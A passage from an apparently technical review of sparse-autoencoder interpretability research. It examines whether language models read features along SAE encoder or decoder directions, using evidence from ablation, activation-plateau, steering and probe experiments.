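In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents whose decoder direction matches a coherent group of tokens rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share whose encoder direction matches such a group starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Both shares are below 1% around layer 11. Liu and Deng conclude that early latents specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

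Early in the model, the stream still consists largely of token embeddings, so a latent that detects a particular token will naturally have an encoder direction e_i with a large component along that token's embedding. This alignment reflects what the latent detects and would be the same whatever the next layer read. The embedding matrix only writes to the stream, so its product with e_i contains no later component's input weights. The result therefore does not show that the model reads along encoder directions early on and decoder directions later.

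Gemma 2 is an exception because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the encoder product also compares e_i with the unembedding's read directions. Encoders and decoders in Gemma 2 pass the semantic test at almost the same rate. However, the thresholds were set separately for the two products, so the rates can't show which direction is closer to what the unembedding reads.

A more relevant result is that, in early layers of Llama, latents whose encoders align with token embeddings can have higher query scores in the next layer's attention than other latents. Since those scores use the decoder direction, this suggests that latents which recognise tokens also write vectors that the next layer's heads respond to. The result still concerns only the size of r·d_i and does not compare it with r·e_i.

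### How much the decoder direction matters

A latent's effect depends on how strongly it fires as well as on its decoder direction. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to separate the two by replacing parts of an SAE. For each latent they averaged

|z_i (∇L·d_i)|

over 200 passages of text, where L measures how far the model's output distribution moves. This estimates the effect of removing the latent, with the gradient ∇L in place of a read direction. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 16,384 latents, and set the threshold so that the top 2% of latents passed. The first count in the table is therefore fixed in advance, and only the differences from it are informative.

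| Encoder | Decoder | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 328 |
| Trained | Random directions | 225 |
| Trained | Trained directions, shuffled among the latents | 170 |
| Random directions | Trained | 3,040 |

With random decoder directions, the count is still 69% of the original. Random directions have no special relation to what the model reads, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence that d_i has one. The score also scales with the length of d_i, and the paper doesn't report the lengths of the random vectors, so part of the drop to 225 may be due to length rather than direction.

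Shuffling gives an even lower count than randomising. The fall from 328 to 170 suggests that a direction matters most in the contexts where its own latent fires. If later layers were especially sensitive to trained decoder directions in general, the shuffled decoder should have given a higher count than the random one. For example, a direction that the model uses for legal text may have little influence on how it continues a recipe.

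The ninefold increase with a random encoder occurs because nearly every latent then fires at some point (16,367 of 16,384), so far more of them can contribute. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the trained encoder acts mainly as a filter that keeps latents off. This is not evidence for or against the model reading along e_i, because e_i affects the score only through z_i.

All four counts are based on a gradient approximation. In a check on 1,000 latents, the approximate score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with activation patching, which measures the effect of swapping in activations from another run. The reported correlation with zero ablation, the kind of intervention Liu and Deng use, was only 0.36, so the counts are a poor guide to what ablating individual latents would do.

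*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a test that does intervene on the model. The test uses latents to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. SAEs with random or nearly random components scored 0.73, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. An SAE can therefore succeed at this kind of editing without learning all of its directions freely from the model's activations.

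The directions may still matter. In one of the baselines, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting vector, but training could still add a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6. Because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given r, this component could provide almost all of r·d_i. An edit can also use many latents at once, and their combined write may have a large component along r even if no single decoder direction does.

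### When the decoder matches but ablation does nothing

Ablation can also miss a direction that a later layer does read. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this mainly in a toy model, where the true feature directions are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In this model, column i of W writes feature i into h, and the output for feature i is computed from the dot product of h with the same column. The read direction is therefore the feature's own direction by construction. If an SAE's decoder direction matches the feature's direction, it also matches the direction the next layer reads.

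The toy model represents 22 of its features well. For each, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature, then ablated that latent on inputs where only that feature was present. Specificity is the drop in the feature's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs. Across a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657. In a later run, it was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. A closer decoder match therefore tends to come with a more specific effect, but the relationship is much weaker in the poor SAE, where checking is most needed.

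In many of the exceptions, the latent never fired for the feature it matched, so there was nothing to remove. This happened for 17 of the 22 features (77%) in the poor SAE. The 22 include every match, and the paper names only one of the 17 as having a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract nevertheless presents the 77% as a share of features with a cosine that high. In the later run, the latent never fired for 3 of the 18 features that reached 0.90 in the poor SAE, and for 2 of 22 in the good one.

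Even these five cases are less puzzling than they sound, because the matching ignored sign. Features 1 and 8 of the toy model point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good SAE has one latent for both. That latent fires on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, yet its absolute cosine with feature 8 is 0.9997. A signed comparison would simply say that the SAE has no latent for feature 8. All five cases in the later run had this form, so they are not examples of a decoder that points the right way while the encoder fails. (Feature absorption, which a later section covers, can produce such cases.)

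The opposite pairs reveal a weakness of ablation. Removing the shared latent had no effect on feature 8 because the latent wasn't active. But forcing the latent to a negative value raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other features' outputs on average. The model reads feature 8 along that axis whether or not the SAE's latent fires. An ablation effect of zero therefore doesn't rule out that later layers respond to d_i, since the latent may have been inactive on that input.

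Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating each concept's direction with a difference of means. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, even with the cosine threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. For the seven, the median specificity was 1.6, so ablation moved the concept's own tokens only slightly more than those of other concepts. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models. The low specificity might also come from poor estimates of the concept directions.

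### One direction, different effects

Removing a latent always changes the stream along the same line, but the effect on the output can differ from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they collected up to 64 prompts on which it fires, removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in all the logits. They checked whether these changes formed a recognisable shape, such as a single direction, a few distinct directions or a low-dimensional subspace.

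Their pointer-like latents are those that fire throughout tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying, looking up a label or completing a made-up rule. There were 239 of these, counting a latent once for each task it came up in. The total includes 57 from a translation task that they regard as a hybrid, since the answers also depend on vocabulary the model already knows. For 159 of the 239, the changes fitted none of the shapes. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse or unresolved effects, 3 had effects in a low-dimensional subspace and 3 had effects along a single direction.

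The effects of each of the 159 unclassified latents may still have something in common across prompts. A latent's effect counted as a single direction only if its logit changes had an average pairwise cosine of at least 0.80. Suppose 70% of the squared length of every change lies along one shared direction and the rest points somewhere different on each prompt. The average cosine would be about 0.7, so the latent would not qualify despite its large and consistent effect.

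Single directions were also rare among latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, where one might expect a more stable effect. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data had one. Low-dimensional structure was more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE.

These findings are evidence against d_i having one fixed meaning for the rest of the network, but individual components could still read along it. Suppose an attention head reads along d_i and responds by copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The head's input changes by the same amount whenever the latent fires at a given strength (apart from normalisation), but its output is "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. A fixed read direction early in the computation can therefore lead to logit changes that have almost nothing in common.

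The variation limits how far Liu and Deng's results generalise. They tested each latent only on the text where it fires most strongly, and in the semantic case they tracked the logit of just one token. A write that reliably raises the logit of "freezer" may change the logits of other tokens differently in each context, and a latent with a large effect at its peak may have a different effect when it fires weakly.

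## Does the model treat decoder directions differently from other directions?

To test whether the model treats decoder directions differently, researchers push an activation by the same amount along decoder directions and along other directions, then compare how strongly later layers respond. Later layers respond clearly more strongly to decoder directions than to uniformly random ones, but the difference shrinks or disappears when the random directions resemble real activations.

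### Activation plateaus

In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose quickly. Artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, showed no such plateau.

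The flat stretch is called an activation plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that plateaus emerge during training and are more sharply defined after further training and in larger models. They seem to depend on the MLP layers. In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP outputs fixed while the activation changes removes the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed makes little difference.

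Computation in superposition gives one reason to expect plateaus. Hänni and colleagues argue that a network computing this way has to suppress interference between features to keep errors from building up across layers. Suppose later layers ignore a feature until its reading passes some threshold. A push of length 1 along the feature's own direction raises its reading by 1. A random push of the same length in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions changes a typical reading by 0.036, and the largest change among 20,000 features is about 0.15. A random push would therefore have to be about seven times as long as a push along a feature's own direction to take any feature past the threshold.

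That calculation assumes that the model reads and writes each feature along the same direction. If a component reads along another direction r, the shortest push that reaches its threshold is along r. For the two overlapping features in an earlier section, a push of length 1 raises the first feature's reading by 1 if the push is along the write direction d₁, and by 1.25 if it is along the dual vector r₁. A plateau test can therefore, in principle, distinguish read directions from write directions, which ablation cannot do.

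Plateaus are weaker evidence for superposition itself, because a model without superposition could also have them. Any model that behaves correctly on many similar inputs has to tolerate small variations in its activations. And if a model reads information along a limited set of directions, most random perturbations will barely change its activations along those directions.

### The first tests on SAE directions

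An early experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used an SAE on the third layer of a four-layer transformer. Jack Lindsey zeroed or doubled the activations of firing latents and compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise from other perturbations of the same size. The latents' directions generally had more influence than the controls, though Lindsey called the results preliminary.

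The results of these experiments depend heavily on the choice of control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and later layers tend to respond more along the high-variance ones. Decoder directions also concentrate along high-variance directions, because the SAE learns them by reconstructing activations. Later layers can therefore respond more to a decoder direction than to a uniformly random one, even if the decoder direction doesn't match any direction they read.

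Heimersheim and Mendel tried to allow for this by comparing pushes towards real activations with pushes towards artificial ones sampled to match the mean and covariance of real activations. Pushes towards real activations left the plateau sooner. But a push from the original activation x towards a target t goes along t − x, so part of its effect comes from removing x. After finding how much this matters, Heimersheim added a note to the report saying he had become less confident in the result.

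Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used the difference between two artificial activations instead, so the direction no longer depended on the original activation. With this correction, real and artificial activations gave directions with almost equal influence. They then tested the decoder directions of latents that were not firing in the passage, using layer 6 of GPT-2 small and about two million tokens.

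All the SAEs' decoder directions had more effect than uniformly random ones. How they compared with the better baseline depended on the type of SAE and on its L0, the average number of latents active at once. SAEs with a lower L0 had more influential directions, and some with a higher L0 had directions with less effect than the baseline. This may be because an SAE with few active latents has to represent more of the activation with each one. Its decoder directions may then combine several features that occur together, which would make them more influential without bringing them closer to any single direction that later layers read.

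Combinations of latents also matter. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from latents and pushed real activations towards them. The table gives the average push length at which the model's response rose most steeply.

| Target of the push | Average length |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
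| Latents chosen to match firing rates and cosine similarities | 21.7 |
| Latents chosen to match firing rates only | 24.8 |
| Random activation with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 |

Swapping each active latent for another that fires about as often produced a target that imitated a real activation only slightly better than a random target did. Matching the angles between latents as well removed most of the remaining difference, although part of the improvement came from the targets being nearer to the starting point. The plateaus around these targets were still weaker than those around real activations.

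### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. A preliminary research update from March 2026 compared such directions with decoder directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It used three contrasts (English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female), each built from thirty matched pairs of prompts.

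The experiment started from ten new prompts on one side of a contrast. It rotated the last token's activation towards the direction under test at an early layer (layer 2 in Gemma and Llama, layer 7 in Qwen) and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so the results reflect only the change in direction. The random baseline used differences between the activations of unrelated prompts.

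Contrastive directions triggered a response at much smaller angles than random ones. In most cases, decoder directions behaved much like random ones. This was true for the latents that fired most strongly on the prompt, latents picked at random, and latents that fire on the other side of the contrast, such as Mandarin latents tested on English prompts. The pattern also held with added vectors instead of rotations, with perturbations at layer 8 of Gemma, and with the response measured as the change in the model's predictions.

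The update interprets this as evidence against SAEs finding the features the model computes with. But the comparison favours contrastive directions, because changing a text from English to Mandarin alters many properties at once, so the contrastive direction may be a sum of many features. Suppose it is an even mixture of 25 orthogonal decoder directions and that a component reads along it, like the neuron in the first section that responded to a hundred latents. A push along the mixture then changes the component's input five times as much as an equal push along any one of the 25 directions, even though the component responds to all of them.

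### Testing mixtures of two directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) asks whether the model is more sensitive to either of two directions than to mixtures of them. If later layers respond to individual features and suppress everything else, splitting a push between two features should weaken its effect.

They begin with an activation a and two candidate directions, which they make orthogonal to a and to each other. A mixing angle φ then defines every blend of the two:

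d(φ) = cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂

At φ = 0 the push is entirely along d₁, at 90° it is entirely along d₂, and at 45° it is an even mixture. For each φ they rotate a towards d(φ) and record the angle α at which the response at the second-to-last layer crosses a threshold. The response is the median over 30 short prompts, and the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum responses that d₁ and d₂ produce alone. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the two pure directions break the plateau, the exponent p is the value that best fits

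(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If α₁ and α₂ are equal and p = 2, the equation gives the same α for every mixture, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The model is then no more sensitive to d₁ and d₂ than to mixtures of them. With p above 2, mixtures break the plateau at a larger α than the pure directions do. The sideways part of the push, which is proportional to sin α, must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long for an even mixture as for a pure direction. As p grows, this factor approaches √2, and the response comes to depend only on whether the push along either direction passes that direction's threshold.

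Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that error correction in superposition requires p above 2. If the response depends on the push v only through a quadratic expression vᵀAv, then p = 2. Such an expression has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of features.

The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, with pushes at layer 2. The last column, calculated from the mean exponent, shows how much longer an even mixture has to be.

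| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| SAE decoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| Optimised for downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | under 1% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | under 1% |

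The optimised directions come from MELBO, which searches for directions along which a perturbation changes later activations most. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, so their value near 2 suggests that high variance alone does not explain the results for SAE directions. The contrastive result also held in five other models, with means between 2.24 and 2.63 across all variations. The paper tested SAE directions only in Gemma-2-9B.

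An effect of 4% is small, and it could also arise if two directions push the later activations in partly opposite ways, so that their effects cancel in a mixture. This could happen even in a linear network, where an average cosine of about −0.08 between the two effects would produce the same delay. The fitted equation has no term for cancellation. Reversing one direction would turn cancellation into reinforcement, so testing both signs would help separate the two explanations.

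### Known features and their limits

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the exponent p tracks closeness to a feature by gradually rotating 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The contrastive directions are only guesses at the model's features, so the researchers repeated the test in a toy network whose features they knew.

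The toy network removes noise from inputs in which two features are present. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. Imperfect estimates of the features could therefore explain why the language-model values are so low, although the paper puts little weight on the toy network's exact numbers.

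The toy network also shows why a high exponent p for decoder directions is compatible with individual components reading along neither the encoder nor the decoder. Each neuron combines a random subset of the features, as in Hänni and colleagues' network. In the toy network, each subset contains roughly 600 to 1,200 features, so the cosine between a neuron's read direction and any one of those features is only 0.03 to 0.04. Yet the network as a whole is more sensitive to feature directions than to mixtures of them.

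In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p above 2 seems to be necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. They also point out that plateaus might come from general robustness, or from later layers pulling activations back towards the region where real activations lie, rather than from error correction on individual features.

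### Can decoder directions be both ordinary and privileged?

The March update found that decoder directions look like random ones, while the June paper found that the model is more sensitive to decoder directions than to their mixtures. Both results can be true because the exponent divides out the model's sensitivity to each direction by itself. Suppose that two decoder directions and a random direction all break the plateau at 40°. A test of single directions would show no difference between them, but if an even mixture of the two decoder directions breaks the plateau at 42°, their exponent is about 2.28.

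The choice of latents also differed. The March update used latents that fired strongly on a particular prompt, along with random latents and latents from the opposite class. The June paper used the 33 latents, out of about 16,000 in the dictionary, that were most active in a sample of 10,000 five-token texts. Such latents may be unusually general or influential, so their exponent is weak evidence about the typical latent.

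These results are still somewhat hard to reconcile. A random difference between activations is a mixture of many features. If p = 2.28 held for an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive decoder directions, the mixture would have to be about a third longer than a push along a single direction to have the same effect, and a test of single directions should be able to detect that gap. Perhaps the 33 latents that the paper tested are privileged and most others are not. Random differences may also include a few features to which the model is especially sensitive, which would offset the effect of spreading the push over many features.

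Neither study tested encoder directions, although the same method would work for them. If a component reads exactly along e_i, a push along d_i must be 1/cos(e_i, d_i) times as long as a push along e_i to have the same effect. With Liu and Deng's average cosine of about 0.55 for early layers of Gemma-2-9B, the push along d_i would be about 1.8 times as long, a much larger difference than the 4% from mixing. The comparison would need to control for variance. An encoder that suppresses interference may point more towards directions in which activations vary little, and later layers tend to respond less to pushes in those directions, regardless of the feature.

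### Training SAEs through the later layers

An ordinary SAE learns from activations alone, so nothing in its training rewards directions that later layers use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective. They fed the SAE's reconstruction into the rest of the model, whose weights stayed fixed, and trained the SAE to minimise

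KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty

where y is the model's normal prediction and ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction. A second version also penalised differences between the original and altered activations at every later layer.

These SAEs needed fewer active latents to preserve the model's predictions. For a similar increase in loss at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the ordinary SAE used 69 latents per token, the purely end-to-end SAE used 28, and the SAE with later-layer penalties used 37. Their decoder directions were also further apart. The average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower in the purely end-to-end SAE than in the ordinary one, and 0.04 lower in the SAE with later-layer penalties. Some of the clustering of decoder directions in ordinary SAEs therefore seems to help with reconstruction more than with prediction.

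But two purely end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different directions. Their reconstructions also led to later activations unlike the model's normal ones, even though the model's predictions were similar. The later-layer penalties made the directions much more consistent between seeds and brought the later activations close to those from an ordinary SAE.

The instability makes sense because adding a component to d_i that no later layer reads would change the loss only through normalisation. End-to-end training can therefore give r·d_i a useful value without making d_i parallel to r.

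Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end training did not make individual directions more influential. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents, the purely end-to-end directions had the least effect on the model's output. Directions from the version with later-layer penalties also had less effect than the ordinary SAE's for short pushes, though the gap narrowed for longer ones. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions spread more evenly through activation space, so they more often point where the model is insensitive. They note that comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may not be fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given number.

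Another approach uses gradients. Anthropic proposed adding two penalties to the SAE loss, one for spreading the estimated effect on the model's loss over many latents and one for leaving some of that effect unexplained. A brief trial in a one-layer transformer produced latents that seemed about as good as ordinary ones. Olmo and colleagues left the reconstruction loss alone and changed which latents the SAE keeps. Their gradient SAE ranks latents by

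z_i + β z_i |d_i·∇L|

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss and β sets how much it counts. A latent can therefore win a place because the output is sensitive to its decoder direction, even if it fires weakly.

When Olmo and colleagues added decoder directions to activations in GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE's directions raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much as an ordinary TopK SAE's directions did. The most influential latents had about the same effect in both SAEs. The difference came mainly from the gradient SAE having fewer latents that had no effect.

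The gradient SAE's decoder directions were also closer together, and those with the nearest neighbours tended to have the largest gradients. In a sample of the 30 most crowded and 30 least crowded latents, the average gradient along the decoder direction was 38% higher for the most crowded, compared with 8% higher in the TopK SAE. The gradient SAE seems to place more latents where the model is sensitive, but that does not mean each latent is aligned with a read direction. Olmo and colleagues also warn that the gradient inside an activation plateau may reveal little about the effect of a larger change to the activation.

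Later work suggests that a small correction is enough to get most of the predictive gain from end-to-end training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the prediction loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. This generally matched or beat full end-to-end training, except in the sparsest SAE. Fully end-to-end SAEs scored worse on several other tests, including an attribute-editing test like the one in the previous section. Karvonen suspects that training on unshuffled tokens may be partly responsible, and notes that the tests might miss representations that are faithful to the model but harder to interpret.

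More than half of the benefit came from rank-2 updates to the SAE's weights. Such an update can shift thousands of decoder directions only within one shared plane, so it cannot turn each of them towards a separate read direction. Much of the improvement must come from correcting an error that the latents share.

Karvonen also measured how far the encoder and decoder directions turned during the short final stage. The decoder directions turned more in the TopK SAEs and in the wider of two ReLU SAEs, but less in the narrower one. A larger change in the decoder is unsurprising, because the prediction loss depends directly on the decoder's output. Karvonen compared the directions only with their own earlier values, so the measurements don't show whether either set moved closer to the model's read directions.

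## Does a direction that detects a feature well also control the model?

A direction can detect a feature well without controlling the model well. Some linear probes detect a property almost perfectly, but adding their directions to the activation barely changes the model's behaviour. The difference between the mean activations for examples with and without the property often steers better, though not always. This evidence is indirect, because these directions are derived from labelled examples rather than from SAEs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares steering or ablating along SAE encoder and decoder directions of equal length.

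### A test based on spill-over

The two overlapping features from earlier have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dual vector r₁ = (1, −0.75) detects the first feature and ignores the second. An SAE that recovered both features and cancelled all the interference would have d₁ as the first latent's decoder direction and r₁ as its encoder direction. We assume that the model has one component reading each feature, and that we push the activation by a vector of length 1. A push along r₁ adds (0.8, −0.6).

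Each cell in the table gives the change in the first reader's input, then the change in the second's. The halfway readers have length 1 and bisect the angle between a feature's direction and its dual. The third push is a control that has the same cosine with d₁ as r₁ does (0.8), but its remaining component points in a random direction orthogonal to both features.

| Push of length 1 | Readers along dual vectors | Readers along decoder directions | Readers halfway between |
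|---|---|---|---|
| Along d₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0.6 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| Along r₁ | 1.25, −0.75 | 0.8, 0 | 0.95, −0.32 |
| Control | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.25 |

d₁ and r₁ differ by at most 25% in their effect on the first reader and have the same effect on halfway readers. A gap of that size could easily have another cause, such as later layers' tendency to respond more along high-variance directions.

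The effect on the second reader is more informative. If the readers use dual vectors, a push along d₁ doesn't change the second reader's input, while a push along r₁ lowers it by 60% of the main effect. If they read along decoder directions, a push along r₁ doesn't change the second reader's input, while a push along d₁ raises it by 60% of the main effect. The control shows whether the way the encoder differs from the decoder matters, since an encoder that differed only by noise would behave like the control.

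Ablation gives a similar pattern. Suppose both features are present, so x = (1.6, 0.8), and we remove the first by subtracting either d₁ or the component of x along r₁. Readings along the dual vectors go from (1, 1) to (0, 1) if we subtract d₁, and to (0, 1.6) if we subtract the component along r₁. Readings along the decoder directions go from (1.6, 1.6) to (0.6, 1) and (0.96, 1.6), respectively. The two subtracted vectors have lengths 1 and 0.8, so a fair comparison would rescale one of them.

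In a real model, the second reading has to come from the model itself, for example from a neuron's input or the logit of a token associated with the second feature. Using the SAE's latents for this reading would be circular, because they read along encoder directions by construction.

### What decoder-only experiments show

Work on SAE steering uses decoder directions almost by default. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, adds them to the residual stream. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) justify this choice by treating the encoder direction as a filter and the decoder direction as a pattern, in the sense used earlier. That distinction is about what the activation contains and doesn't establish how later layers read it.

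Experiments with decoder directions can still fill in the first row of the table. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest push along each of many refusal-related latents that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents with close neighbours in decoder space tended to need smaller pushes. At layer 20, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the required push was −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suggest that the push also activates neighbouring features that promote refusal. We would expect such spill-over from d₁ if the model reads along decoder directions.

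However, Khan and colleagues measured only refusals, so we don't know whether neighbouring latents contribute to the effect. A latent with many refusal-related neighbours may simply lie closer to whatever direction promotes refusal. The previous section also described SAEs in which the latents with the most close neighbours had unusually large gradients, which would make them easier to steer even without spill-over.

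Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects more directly. Duan added the decoder directions of 300 latents in each of four models, counted how many latents of a second SAE at a later layer changed by more than a small threshold, and divided that count by the size of the change in the logits. Crowding among decoder directions was the main predictor of how cleanly a latent steered in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2-2B, the leading predictor was the geometry of the encoder directions, though prediction was weaker there. But the residual stream carries the added vector to the later layer, where the second SAE's encoders read it. Some of the counted changes would therefore occur even if no layer in between responded to the added vector.

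A vector designed to avoid side effects can steer better than a decoder direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes how to build a steering vector that targets a chosen latent. Over nine tasks, these vectors scored higher on average than the latents' decoder directions on a measure that combines the intended behaviour with coherence. If later layers read along dual vectors and the decoder directions were accurate, steering along the decoder direction would already have the fewest side effects. The result is therefore some evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but inaccurate decoder directions could explain it as well as later layers reading along other vectors could.

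*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compares decoder directions in Qwen3-1.7B with random directions that distort the activation by the same amount, as measured by its change in length and its cosine with the original. Suppressing three latents at once replaced the content of recipes and instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 responses, against 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Using encoder directions in place of the random ones would provide the missing comparison between encoder and decoder directions. In the same study, standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, did not flag settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so an encoder–decoder comparison at high strength would need a better check.

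### Probes and differences of means

With supervised directions, a linear probe can stand in for the encoder and a difference of means for the decoder. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) compared the two on 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It defines a direction's capacity as how much the model's output changes, in any way, per unit of a small push along that direction. Differences of means had 26.4% more capacity than probes, and both had more than random directions.

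As a rough illustration, suppose that both readers in the toy example matter equally to the output, and that we measure the total response by the square root of the sum of their squared responses. If the readers use dual vectors, the total response is 1.46 for the push along r₁ and 1 for the push along d₁. If they read along decoder directions, it is 0.8 for r₁ and 1.17 for d₁. The finding that differences of means control the model better than probes therefore favours reading along decoder-like directions. But differences of means also tend to lie along high-variance directions, and probes trained on limited data pick up noise that no component reads. Either could explain the gap.

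Steering scores are harder to interpret, because d₁ can score better under either hypothesis. If the model reads along decoder directions, d₁ has a larger effect on the intended reader. If it reads along dual vectors, d₁ doesn't affect the other reader, which should help fluency.

Shafran and Geva then tried to improve the probes. For each concept, they found the 128 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 directions with the greatest average capacity and trained a new probe confined to the space those directions span. They added each probe's direction while the model generated text and scored the text on fluency and expression of the concept.

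| Model | Median gain in steering score over a plain probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Shafran and Geva chose the space for its effect on the output, so some gain was expected. It is more surprising that confining the probes to this space reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of a plain probe's direction must therefore lie where later layers hardly respond, even though that part contributes slightly to accuracy. The confined probes often steered about as well as differences of means.

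Shafran and Geva also calculated, for each context, the direction that would most increase the probability of a concept's words. For the same concept in two contexts, these directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. So no single encoder or decoder direction can be best for promoting a concept in every context, though either could still match the input weights of a single component.

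### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a case in which a difference of means also fails to control the model. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real things and invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" They then looked for directions that separate the two kinds of question, and found that a linear probe and the difference of means both did so perfectly. But adding the difference of means to the activation made the model refuse fewer questions about invented things and fabricate more answers.

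An SAE latent also detected a feature well but failed to control the model. It fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals. A latent can therefore detect something without its decoder direction having the expected effect. Galeone and colleagues did not add the encoder direction, so its effect remains untested here.

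The directions that did work came from the unembedding. Galeone and colleagues took the average row for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average row for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. They built a second direction similarly from words that begin a refusal. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.12, which the paper presents as a gap between detecting an invented entity and acting on it. Both include "I" among the favoured words and "The" among the opposing ones, which may account for some of their similarity.

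The evidence that only the second direction controls the model is weak. On 20 invented entities, the model refused 12 questions with no push, 17 with a push along the first direction, and 16 with a push along the part of the second that is orthogonal to the first. A push along the first direction rotated 15° towards the second gave 18 refusals. On a harder set, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, but Galeone and colleagues did not report results for the unrotated direction on that set.

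Unembedding rows are read directions, so adding them changes which words the model produces, as expected. Galeone and colleagues applied these pushes in the last six of 26 layers, where little computation remains before the output. The experiment therefore shows that one can control a model through a read direction of its final component. It is weaker evidence about how the middle layers read a feature such as "this entity is invented", which may affect many things besides refusal.

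In the same study, one direction both detected and controlled the output format. This direction, the difference between the unembedding rows for an opening brace and a code-fence marker, distinguished clean JSON from JSON wrapped in a code block. Adding it removed the wrapping from every response, whereas none of 100 random directions did. A direction derived from the activations for the two formats also detected the difference, even though it was nearly orthogonal to the first.

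### When an average of probes works

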